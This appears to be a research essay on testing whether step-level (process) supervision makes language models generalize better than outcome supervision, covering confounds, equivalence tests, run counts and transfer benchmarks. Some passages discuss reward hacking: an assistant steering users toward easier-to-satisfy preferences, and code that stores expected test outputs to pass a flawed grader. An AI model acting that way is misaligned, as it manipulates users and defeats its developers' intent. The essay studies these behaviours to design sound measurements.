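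If a process-supervised model writes out its reasoning more fully than an outcome-supervised one, the extra text could also explain a gap between them. Researchers should therefore give both models the same initial format training and the same token limits, and test them at several limits. It would also help to include a model rewarded only for format. If its transfer improves as much as the process-supervised model's, the step labels have contributed only a useful way of writing.

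The rule for combining step scores can also make answers longer. Qiu and colleagues' reward averages the step scores. A solution with three sound steps and one wrong one averages 0.75, but adding four trivial sound steps raises the average to 0.875. If the scores are multiplied instead, extra steps can't raise the product, and any step scored even slightly below 1 lowers it. The same step labels can therefore encourage long solutions under one rule and short ones under another, so a gap between the models that appears under only one rule comes from that rule rather than from the type of supervision.

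### Are the models still different after training?

All these controls assume that models learn different things from outcome and process labels, which may not be true of reward models in mathematics. Uesato and colleagues compared their ORM's predictions with both kinds of label on the validation solutions for the PRM. The predictions matched the human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but matched the outcome labels, the kind the ORM had been trained on, only 77 per cent. The researchers suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier to learn than working out the answer and checking it.

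Part of this result could come from how outcome labels work. If a solution goes wrong at its last step, every earlier step has the outcome label "incorrect", even though it is sound. An ORM given only the sound beginning of a solution will often predict "correct", which matches the step label but not the outcome label. However, Uesato and colleagues found similar results when they counted only final steps, where the ORM has the whole solution as input.

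Other results suggest that the ORM was checking reasoning. Using it to choose among the SFT model's solutions reduced the trace error from 11.4 to 4.4 per cent. Trace error covers only solutions with right answers, so an ORM that had learned only to recognize right answers wouldn't have reduced it. An ORM also chose the final solutions for policies that started from the prompted base model. Of these, the policy trained directly on final answers had a trace error of 12.4 per cent, compared with 5.5 per cent for the one trained against an ORM. Although the ORM learned from outcome labels, it apparently provided something closer to feedback on steps.

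They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* makes this condition precise. Its lower limit for the information that a model's reasoning contains about which steps are sound is

H(D | R) − H(error rate) − H(D | Y, R).

H(D | R) is the uncertainty, before the model reasons, about whether the answer is right. H(error rate) is the uncertainty corresponding to the share of wrong verdicts. H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if someone knew which steps were sound.

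Suppose half the solutions are right and the model has no advance information about which ones, so the uncertainty starts at 1 bit. If 5 per cent of its verdicts are wrong and knowing which steps are sound would leave 0.2 bits of uncertainty, its reasoning must contain at least 1 − 0.29 − 0.2 = 0.51 bits about the steps. If knowing which steps are sound would leave 0.8 bits, the formula gives −0.09, so it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning contains any information about the steps. This could happen, for example, when an assistant's success depends mostly on whether it found the right website rather than on whether its reasoning was valid.

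The experiments fit this account fairly well. The 4-billion-parameter model's ProcessBench score rose from 63.8 to 77.7 after the model was trained on 3,200 solutions with only outcome labels. A version that already wrote longer reasoning improved from 60.3 to 85.2. Three models improved by only 2.5 to 5.4 points at finding the first error in tasks that required tools or several rounds of interaction, where success depends less closely on individual steps.

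During training, the correlation between accuracy on outcomes and accuracy on steps ranged from 0.78 to 1.00. This is limited evidence that the two abilities are linked, because any two scores that rise steadily during training will be strongly correlated. In one exception, a 7-billion-parameter model kept getting better at judging outcomes, but its judgement of steps peaked early and then got worse. It may have learned to tell that a solution was wrong without finding the mistake.

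Outcome labels may also have brought out an ability the models already had. The models were prompted to check every paragraph of a solution, and they could do this moderately well before training. It is therefore unclear whether outcome labels could teach a model to judge steps from scratch.

Models trained to solve problems don't seem to learn to judge steps in the same way. As a control, the researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems, with a reward for correct final answers. Its ProcessBench score was 63.8 before training and 62.8 after. The similarity between outcome and process supervision may therefore apply to reward models but not to policies trained directly on final answers. The score doesn't show that the model's own steps were unsound, since writing good steps and judging someone else's are different skills.

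If a comparison finds no gap, it may therefore be because judging steps doesn't improve generalization, or because the ORM has learned to judge steps too. An ORM that has learned this is a poor control for testing whether judging steps improves generalization, just as patients who get the same drug from another source are a poor control group in a drug trial. The result would still be useful to a developer, because it would show that cheaper outcome labels are enough.

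To tell these cases apart, a researcher can test how well both reward models find errors before using them to train policies. If the PRM finds errors much better but the resulting policies transfer equally well, better judgement of steps probably doesn't help transfer in that setting. If both reward models find errors equally well, the experiment hasn't tested whether better judgement of steps helps.

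### Step labels without human endorsement

The safety claim depends on people endorsing the reasoning, and labelling every step doesn't guarantee that they would. Monte Carlo step labels, for instance, reward progress towards the right answer, whether or not anyone would approve of the step. An unjustified guess that happens to be right may therefore score higher than a sound step that leads to a difficult calculation.

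The difference matters most when a model can influence the people or systems that evaluate it. For example, the assistant that Uesato and colleagues describe could raise its satisfaction ratings by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people judge each action on its own merits, an action earns no extra reward for the preference changes it later causes. But if the step labels estimate eventual satisfaction, an action that makes users easier to please gets a higher score. Such labels are as detailed as other process supervision, but they keep the incentive that process supervision is claimed to remove.

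Human step labels can also depend partly on outcomes. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a reference solution and defined a major mistake as a step that contained incorrect information or had to be undone before the model could reach the correct solution. An annotator following this definition would reject a valid step that led to a dead end. DataPRM's labels depend on progress too. A failed attempt to open a file scores 0.5 if the error message could help the model recover, while a mistake it can't recover from scores 0.

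An experiment needs four groups of models to separate the effect of the labels' detail from the effect of their source. The percentages below are invented scores on unfamiliar problems.

| | Labels based on eventual success | Labels based on people's judgement of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One label per solution | Answer check: 50% | Is the whole solution sound? 52% |
| One label per step | Monte Carlo estimate: 54% | Is this step sound? 59% |

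The usual comparison between an answer check and human step labels would find a gap of nine points. The other two groups separate the effect of labelling every step from the effect of using human judgement. Labelling every step adds four points when the labels depend on success and seven when they depend on human judgement. Using human judgement adds two points for whole solutions and five for steps. A study whose only step labels were Monte Carlo labels would find the four-point benefit but could not measure the effect of human judgement.

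Lightman and colleagues' small comparison covered three of these four groups, using a large PRM in place of human labellers. It showed that more detailed labels from the PRM helped on familiar problems. It had no group with Monte Carlo labels, so it did not show whether step labels based on success would have helped as much.

People should label steps without seeing the correct answer, and should judge separately whether each step is valid and whether it helps. A formal proof checker could provide a further comparison, because it can confirm that a step is valid without anyone understanding or endorsing it. If models trained on the checker's labels generalized as well as those trained on human labels of equal accuracy, validity would be enough to explain the generalization. Mathematics may be a poor place to look for a difference, though, since people usually endorse a mathematical step because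 it is valid.

### Measures that don't favour either side

A process-supervised model has been trained to write steps that score well, so judging both models by the quality of their steps gives it an advantage, even if it has only learned the graders' preferences. Judging them by final-answer accuracy gives the outcome-supervised model a similar advantage.

Reward models show signs of this problem. In the earlier comparison of label sources, the PRM trained on human step labels was the best at finding errors that people had marked but the worst at choosing solutions with correct answers. The training sets also differed in size, but human step labels seem to help most on the test that most resembles them.

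A researcher can directly test the safety claim that people can predict the behaviour of process-supervised models more easily. This measure is more neutral because neither model has been trained to make its successes and failures predictable. People would study a model's solutions to familiar problems and then estimate its chance of success on each unfamiliar one. The researcher would compare these estimates with the actual results. The two models should have similar overall accuracy on the unfamiliar problems, because a model that nearly always fails is easy to predict.

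Another test could give both models new tasks with a flawed grader. For example, the grader for a programming task might accept any code that passes the visible tests, including code that stores the expected outputs. The researcher would use hidden tests and a code review to count how often each model exploits the flaw. This measures whether a model does what its developers intended when the reward doesn't require it. Neither model should have been trained on tasks with similar flaws.

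Small changes to problems are easier to test in mathematics. A researcher can add an irrelevant number or remove a needed fact, then check whether the model ignores the number or points out the missing fact. This test is still fairly close to final-answer accuracy, so it is less neutral than the other measures, but it can reveal shortcuts that ordinary test problems miss.

### What each result would support

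The table assumes that the models have equal data and compute, that the process-supervised model initially transfers better except where stated, and that the experiment is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Each claim applies only to the kinds of models and problems in the experiment.

| Result | Strongest claim it would support |
|---|---|
| The gap disappears when both models learn from the same policy's solutions | The source of the solutions caused the gap |
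| The gap disappears when outcome supervision also rewards varied answers | Process supervision helped by keeping answers varied, which other methods can do too |
| Shuffled step scores work as well as real ones | More varied rewards helped, but information about the steps didn't |
| The gap disappears when the labels are equally accurate | Cleaner labels improve generalization |
| Monte Carlo step labels beat answer checks | Detailed feedback on progress improves generalization |
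| Human step labels beat Monte Carlo labels of similar accuracy, but not a proof checker's labels | Rewarding valid steps improves generalization more than rewarding progress |
| Human step labels also beat a proof checker's labels of similar accuracy | Human endorsement adds something beyond validity |
| The gap appears only in step quality | The process-supervised model learned what its labels rewarded |
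| There is no gap, and the ORM finds errors as well as the PRM | Outcome labels can replace step labels here, but the value of judging steps remains untested |
| There is no gap, although the PRM finds errors much better | Better judgement of steps did not improve generalization here |

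## How should such an experiment be designed?

The proposed experiment below would test whether step labels improve transfer when models are equally accurate on familiar problems. Its settings and results are invented unless a source is named.

The researchers should write down the whole plan before training, because many of its details can change which method looks better. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, did this for a round of RL on a model that reasons in Greek. The model's compliance with an instruction to think in English rose by 9.1 points, which they reported as a real gain but below their preset target. Without a written target, they could easily have called the result a success.

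### The plan

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Main question | Direct effect of step labels on transfer |
| Secondary question | Total effect at equal numbers of labelled solutions |
| Base models | One open 7-billion-parameter model, and one from another developer for a smaller repeat |
| Shared pool | 20,000 solutions to 5,000 problems, all written by the base model |
| Outcome arm | Reward model trained on final-answer checks |
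| Process arm | Reward model trained on people's step labels |
| Label budgets | 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 solutions |
| Matching measure | Average accuracy over four sampled answers per problem |
| Smallest gap of interest | 2 points of transfer accuracy |

Every solution in the pool gets both kinds of label. People mark the first invalid step without seeing the correct answer, and a program checks the final answer. At the earlier hypothetical price of $2 per solution, the step labels would cost $40,000.

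The two reward models have the same size, starting weights and number of training steps. Each then scores whole rollouts to train its own policy, with the same RL settings for both. In the process arm, the reward is the lowest score of any step in the rollout, so a policy can't raise it by adding trivial steps. The control arms that test rival explanations use the same pool and settings.

The budget rule gives both models the same number of labelled solutions and policy updates. The researchers also record what the labels and compute cost, so that a developer can work out the result for a fixed amount of money.

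The plan also allows outcome-supervised models to catch up in accuracy by training on more labelled solutions from the same pool or for more updates, but not by starting from a stronger base model.

The experiment should also test all models with the same software, hardware and sampling settings. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, could move accuracy on small mathematics tests by up to 15 points, and changing the hardware moved it by up to 8. They recommend giving each model its own best temperature, which is reasonable for ranking finished models. Here it would add another difference between the arms, so the proposal fixes one temperature and repeats the main test at two others.

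### Several budgets and many checkpoints

Each run saves a checkpoint every 20 updates, up to 600. The researchers find each run's closest checkpoints to 55, 60, 65 and 70 per cent in-distribution accuracy, and compare the two arms' transfer scores at each level. Comparing them at only one level could mislead, since the method that transfers better at 55 per cent may transfer worse at 70.

Training at several label budgets also lets researchers check the match. One outcome-supervised run might reach 65 per cent halfway through training with 20,000 labelled solutions, and another only at the end with 5,000. If both transfer equally well, how a model reached 65 per cent probably matters little. If they differ by three points, then a three-point gap between process-supervised and outcome-supervised models could also come from how they reached 65 per cent, rather than from the type of supervision.

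*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) compares two RL methods in this way. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the new method scored 0.276 after 170 steps, and the baseline peaked at 0.274 after 300 steps. This is good evidence that the new method learns faster. But a transfer test on these two checkpoints would compare a model that was still improving with one that had peaked.

Transfer scores also fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared two training runs on a programming test. Averaging each run's results over five consecutive checkpoints increased the gap between the runs from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. The proposed experiment averages scores in the same way, over the matched checkpoint and the two on either side of it.

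The rule for choosing checkpoints is part of the training method being tested, so researchers have to apply it again in every run. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, define a run as training, checkpoint selection and evaluation together.

### Confirming the match

The researchers should choose checkpoints with a selection set of 2,000 in-distribution problems, then measure them on a separate confirmation set of 4,000 in-distribution problems to guard against regression to the mean. If the arms differ on the confirmation set, using it to choose new checkpoints would make it another selection set.

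A non-significant difference on the confirmation set doesn't show that the arms are equal. Suppose the 95 per cent interval for the process arm's advantage in accuracy runs from −3 to +4 points. The process arm could still be 4 points more accurate, and if each point of in-distribution accuracy adds 0.8 points of transfer, that would explain 3.2 points of a transfer gap. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which deals with the same problem in developers' claims that compression hasn't harmed a model, commits in advance not to treat a non-significant difference as equivalence.

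An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim of equality. The researchers choose a margin δ and test two hypotheses, that the difference is −δ or lower and that it is +δ or higher. If they can reject each at the 5 per cent level, they conclude that the true difference is between −δ and +δ. This is the same as checking that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies in that range.

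The proposal sets the margin δ at 1 point, which limits the effect of a mismatch to about 0.8 points of transfer. The margin has to be fixed beforehand because its size can determine the result. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), five of ten pairs of language models counted as equivalent at a margin of 0.02 in loss, and all ten did at 0.03.

For an 80 per cent chance of confirming equivalence when the arms are truly equal, Knopov and Shvai's formula gives the number of runs per arm as

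n ≥ 2s² × (1.645 + 1.282)² / δ²,

where s is the standard deviation of the scores between runs. With s = 1.5 points and δ = 1, this is 39 runs. Matching makes the test more affordable, because the researchers have chosen checkpoints with similar accuracy. If s falls to 0.7 among the matched checkpoints, nine runs are enough, or ten after a correction for small samples.

Tests with only two or three runs per method have almost no chance of confirming equivalence. In Knopov and Shvai's example, two methods of training image models differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, but two runs of each weren't enough to confirm equivalence within 0.01. In their simulations, the chance of confirming it was about 3 per cent. Even if the methods had been identical, an 80 per cent chance would have required 12 runs of each.

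### How many problems?

Suppose the models score about 65 per cent on the transfer test, and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2-point gap at the 5 per cent significance level. The significance level and the chance of detection together contribute a factor of (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 7.85 to the required sample size.

If each arm answers different problems, the variance of one answer is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, and each arm needs

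7.85 × 2 × 0.2275 / 0.02² ≈ 8,900 problems.

If both arms answer the same problems and the models disagree on 20 per cent of them, a paired analysis needs only

7.85 × 0.20 / 0.02² ≈ 3,900 problems.

The assumption of 20 per cent is slightly optimistic. Wang found that on many tests the variance of the difference between two models is close to p(1 − p), where p is their accuracy. At 65 per cent accuracy, the variance is 0.2275, so the experiment would need about 4,500 problems.

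Sampling several answers per problem reduces the number of problems needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the variance that comes from the choice of problems from the variance between a model's answers to the same problem. Sampling more answers reduces only the second kind. On MATH500, Wang's results imply that the choice of problems usually accounts for less than a fifth of the total. If it contributes 0.04 of the total variance of 0.20, four answers per problem leave a variance of 0.04 + 0.16/4 = 0.08, and about 1,600 problems are enough. Each model then writes about 6,300 answers instead of 3,900, so this doesn't save compute.

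These figures apply only if the problems are independent. Problems generated from the same template are not independent, because a model that fails one will probably fail others. For one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. Offsetting that would take nine times as many problems, so it is better to use many templates with a few problems each.

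### How many training runs?

Comparing one training run per method shows only which of the two models is better. If repeated runs of the same method vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2 ≈ 2.1 points, even with unlimited test problems. This is larger than the gap the researchers want to detect.

*Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with a reward for accuracy and three times with a reward for faithful reasoning, then measured how strongly the model's behaviour depended on its reasoning. The results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 with the accuracy reward, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 with the faithfulness reward. Each result was statistically significant by itself, but the runs varied more than the two rewards differed, so a researcher with one run of each could have found either reward better.

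The number of runs per arm needed to detect a gap of Δ points is 2 × 7.85 × (s/Δ)². For a 2-point gap, this gives:

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 1.0 points | 4 |
| 1.5 points | 9 |
| 3.0 points | 36 |
| 4.4 points | 76 |

Published values cover this whole range. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports variation of 0.3 points over three runs, and *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write code. In *PRIOR* (2026), two starting points for the same RL training gave 0.2 and 1.1. Most values in *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) are between 1 and 3, but one is 6.9. The assumption of 1.5 is therefore plausible, but it should be checked in a pilot.

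The highest value in the table comes from Kirouane and Petrocheilos, whose three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent. They suspect the spread comes more from an occasional training failure than from ordinary variation. Dropping failed runs would favour whichever method fails more often, so the plan should say in advance that these runs stay in the analysis of the total effect and that the failure rate will be reported for each arm.

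A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of the variation between runs. From their four runs, Knopov and Shvai could say only that each method probably needed between 4 and 3,542 runs. They recommend planning with an upper confidence limit on the variance instead of the pilot's estimate. If six pilot runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the upper limit at 80 per cent confidence is about 2.2 points, which calls for 19 runs per arm. The variation can also depend on the amount of training data, and *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026), a study of Bayesian neural networks, warns that it can peak suddenly at some dataset sizes. The pilot should therefore include more than one label budget.

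Nine runs are enough only for a conclusion about the particular problems in the test. A conclusion about all problems of that kind must also account for variation from the choice of problems. With 3,900 problems, this raises the number of runs to about 12 after a correction for small samples. If the pilot supports the assumption of 1.5 points, the proposal is to use 12 runs per arm at the budget of 10,000 labelled solutions and four per arm at each of the other three budgets, for a total of 48 runs across the two main arms.

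The researchers can also use some of these runs to test the analysis. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts an earlier design that compared two samples from the same model, which should not differ, and included conditions with known effects. The researchers could split the 12 outcome-supervised runs into two groups of six and check that the analysis finds no gap between them. They could also train a few models on a wider range of subjects, which should make those models transfer better, and check that the analysis detects the difference.

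### Transfer tests at increasing distance

*Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) shows why one transfer test isn't enough. It reports on models fine-tuned to imitate how people carry out tasks as well as what they choose. Their advantage over ordinarily fine-tuned models shrank on aspects of behaviour left out of training and largely disappeared on different tasks. The study concerns human-like behaviour rather than mathematics, but the benefits of step labels could transfer in a similarly limited way.

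The proposal uses five tests with 800 problems each:

| Test | Change from the training problems |
|---|---|
| Altered | A detail changes, and with it the answer |
| Harder | The same kind of problem, with more steps |
| Combined | Two trained skills in one problem |
| Shortcut fails | The problem looks familiar, but the usual method gives a wrong answer |
| New subject | Chemistry and logic |

Programs can generate most of these problems. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) does this with puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. It changes one statement in a puzzle so that the solution is different but the principle needed is the same and the difficulty is about the same. A model that solves the original but fails the altered version has probably memorized the answer. *OMEGA* (2025) provides the next three kinds: problems more complex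 than those in training, problems that combine skills, and problems that look familiar but need an unconventional strategy.

The fourth test is the closest to the safety claim. Researchers can build a shortcut into the training problems. For example, many problems could ask for a length and lead to x² − x − 6 = 0, whose solutions are 3 and −2, so the positive solution is always right. A policy that drops the negative solution without explanation gets full marks from an answer check, but a careful annotator would mark that step as unjustified. In the transfer test, x is a temperature stated to be below zero, so the answer is −2. If training on step labels teaches sound reasoning, the process arm's lead should be largest here.

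*MATH-Perturb* offers ready-made problems of this kind. On its harder changes, it attributes many errors to models applying a memorized technique without checking whether it still fits. But it has only 279 original problems. If two models disagree on 20 per cent of them, a single comparison could reliably detect only a gap of about 7.5 points or more.

New problems also reduce the risk that the base model has already seen the answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained with RL did much worse on AIME 2025 than their results on earlier problems suggested, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos found leaked test problems that standard checks had missed. The researchers should search the available training data for close matches and, before any training, test the base model on original and altered versions of the same problems. A large drop on the altered versions suggests a leak.

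The main result is the average over the five tests, which together have 4,000 problems. The researchers report the shortcut test separately, and on that test they could detect a gap of roughly three points.

### Reading the results

Suppose the process arm is 6 points more accurate on familiar problems when both arms have 10,000 labelled solutions. The table shows three possible results for transfer, each given as the process arm's lead in points.

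| Pattern | Lead at equal labels | Lead at equal accuracy | 95% interval at equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.3 | −1.1 to 1.7 |
| B | 8 | 3.4 | 2.0 to 4.8 |
| C | 6 | 1.3 | −0.1 to 2.7 |

In pattern A, step labels improve transfer, but nearly all of the improvement comes from higher capability. At equal accuracy, the 90 per cent interval for the remaining lead is about −0.9 to 1.5 points, which is below the plan's smallest gap of interest, 2 points. This result gives a developer reason to buy step labels, but it doesn't support the safety claim.

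Pattern B matches the safety claim's prediction, especially if the lead is larger on the shortcut test and appears at every level of accuracy. But the outcome-supervised runs needed more labels or more updates to catch up, and this extra training may have transferred poorly. It would explain the whole lead only if it lowered transfer by 3.4 / 6 ≈ 0.57 points for each point of accuracy gained. The researchers can check whether that is plausible by comparing outcome-supervised runs that reached the same accuracy with different numbers of labels. If the extra training instead transferred unusually well, it could hide a real direct effect in pattern A.

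Pattern C is inconclusive. The lead isn't significant at the 5 per cent level, but the 90 per cent interval reaches 2.5 points, so the researchers can't rule out a lead of 2 points either. They should report the interval and say how many more runs would settle the question.

### What a smaller team could do

A team that can't afford 48 training runs can still learn something useful by testing released models. Hochlehnert and colleagues list open reasoning models by base model and training method. For example, they list one model trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B) and two trained from it with RL (Oat-Zero-7B and LIMR). Comparing these models can't show the effect of human step labels, because each comes from a single run and the SFT model was trained to imitate another model's solutions. But testing them would show how often models disagree on the transfer problems,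 how closely transfer accuracy follows in-distribution accuracy, and whether any test is too easy or too hard.

Released reward models allow a more direct comparison that requires no training. The team samples eight solutions per problem from one policy and has every reward model choose among them. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, a reward model trained on Monte Carlo step labels averaged 69.2 per cent in such a test, and one trained on outcome labels averaged 68.8. A reasoning model with no reward-model training scored 72.8, so differences between base models can outweigh the type of label. The team should therefore group reward models by base model, match them on familiar problems and then compare them on altered ones.

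The analysis needs little new software. *evalci* (2026) is a free library that handles paired results and groups of related problems, and corrects for multiple comparisons. In a public comparison of models, it found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

The most useful step for a team with a modest training budget would be to repeat the small-scale comparison by Lightman and colleagues and add the transfer test it lacked. The team would train small reward models on the same PRM800K solutions, once with the human step labels and once with final-answer labels, using different amounts of data and at least five runs for each. It would then match the reward models on MATH performance and compare them on new competition and science questions.
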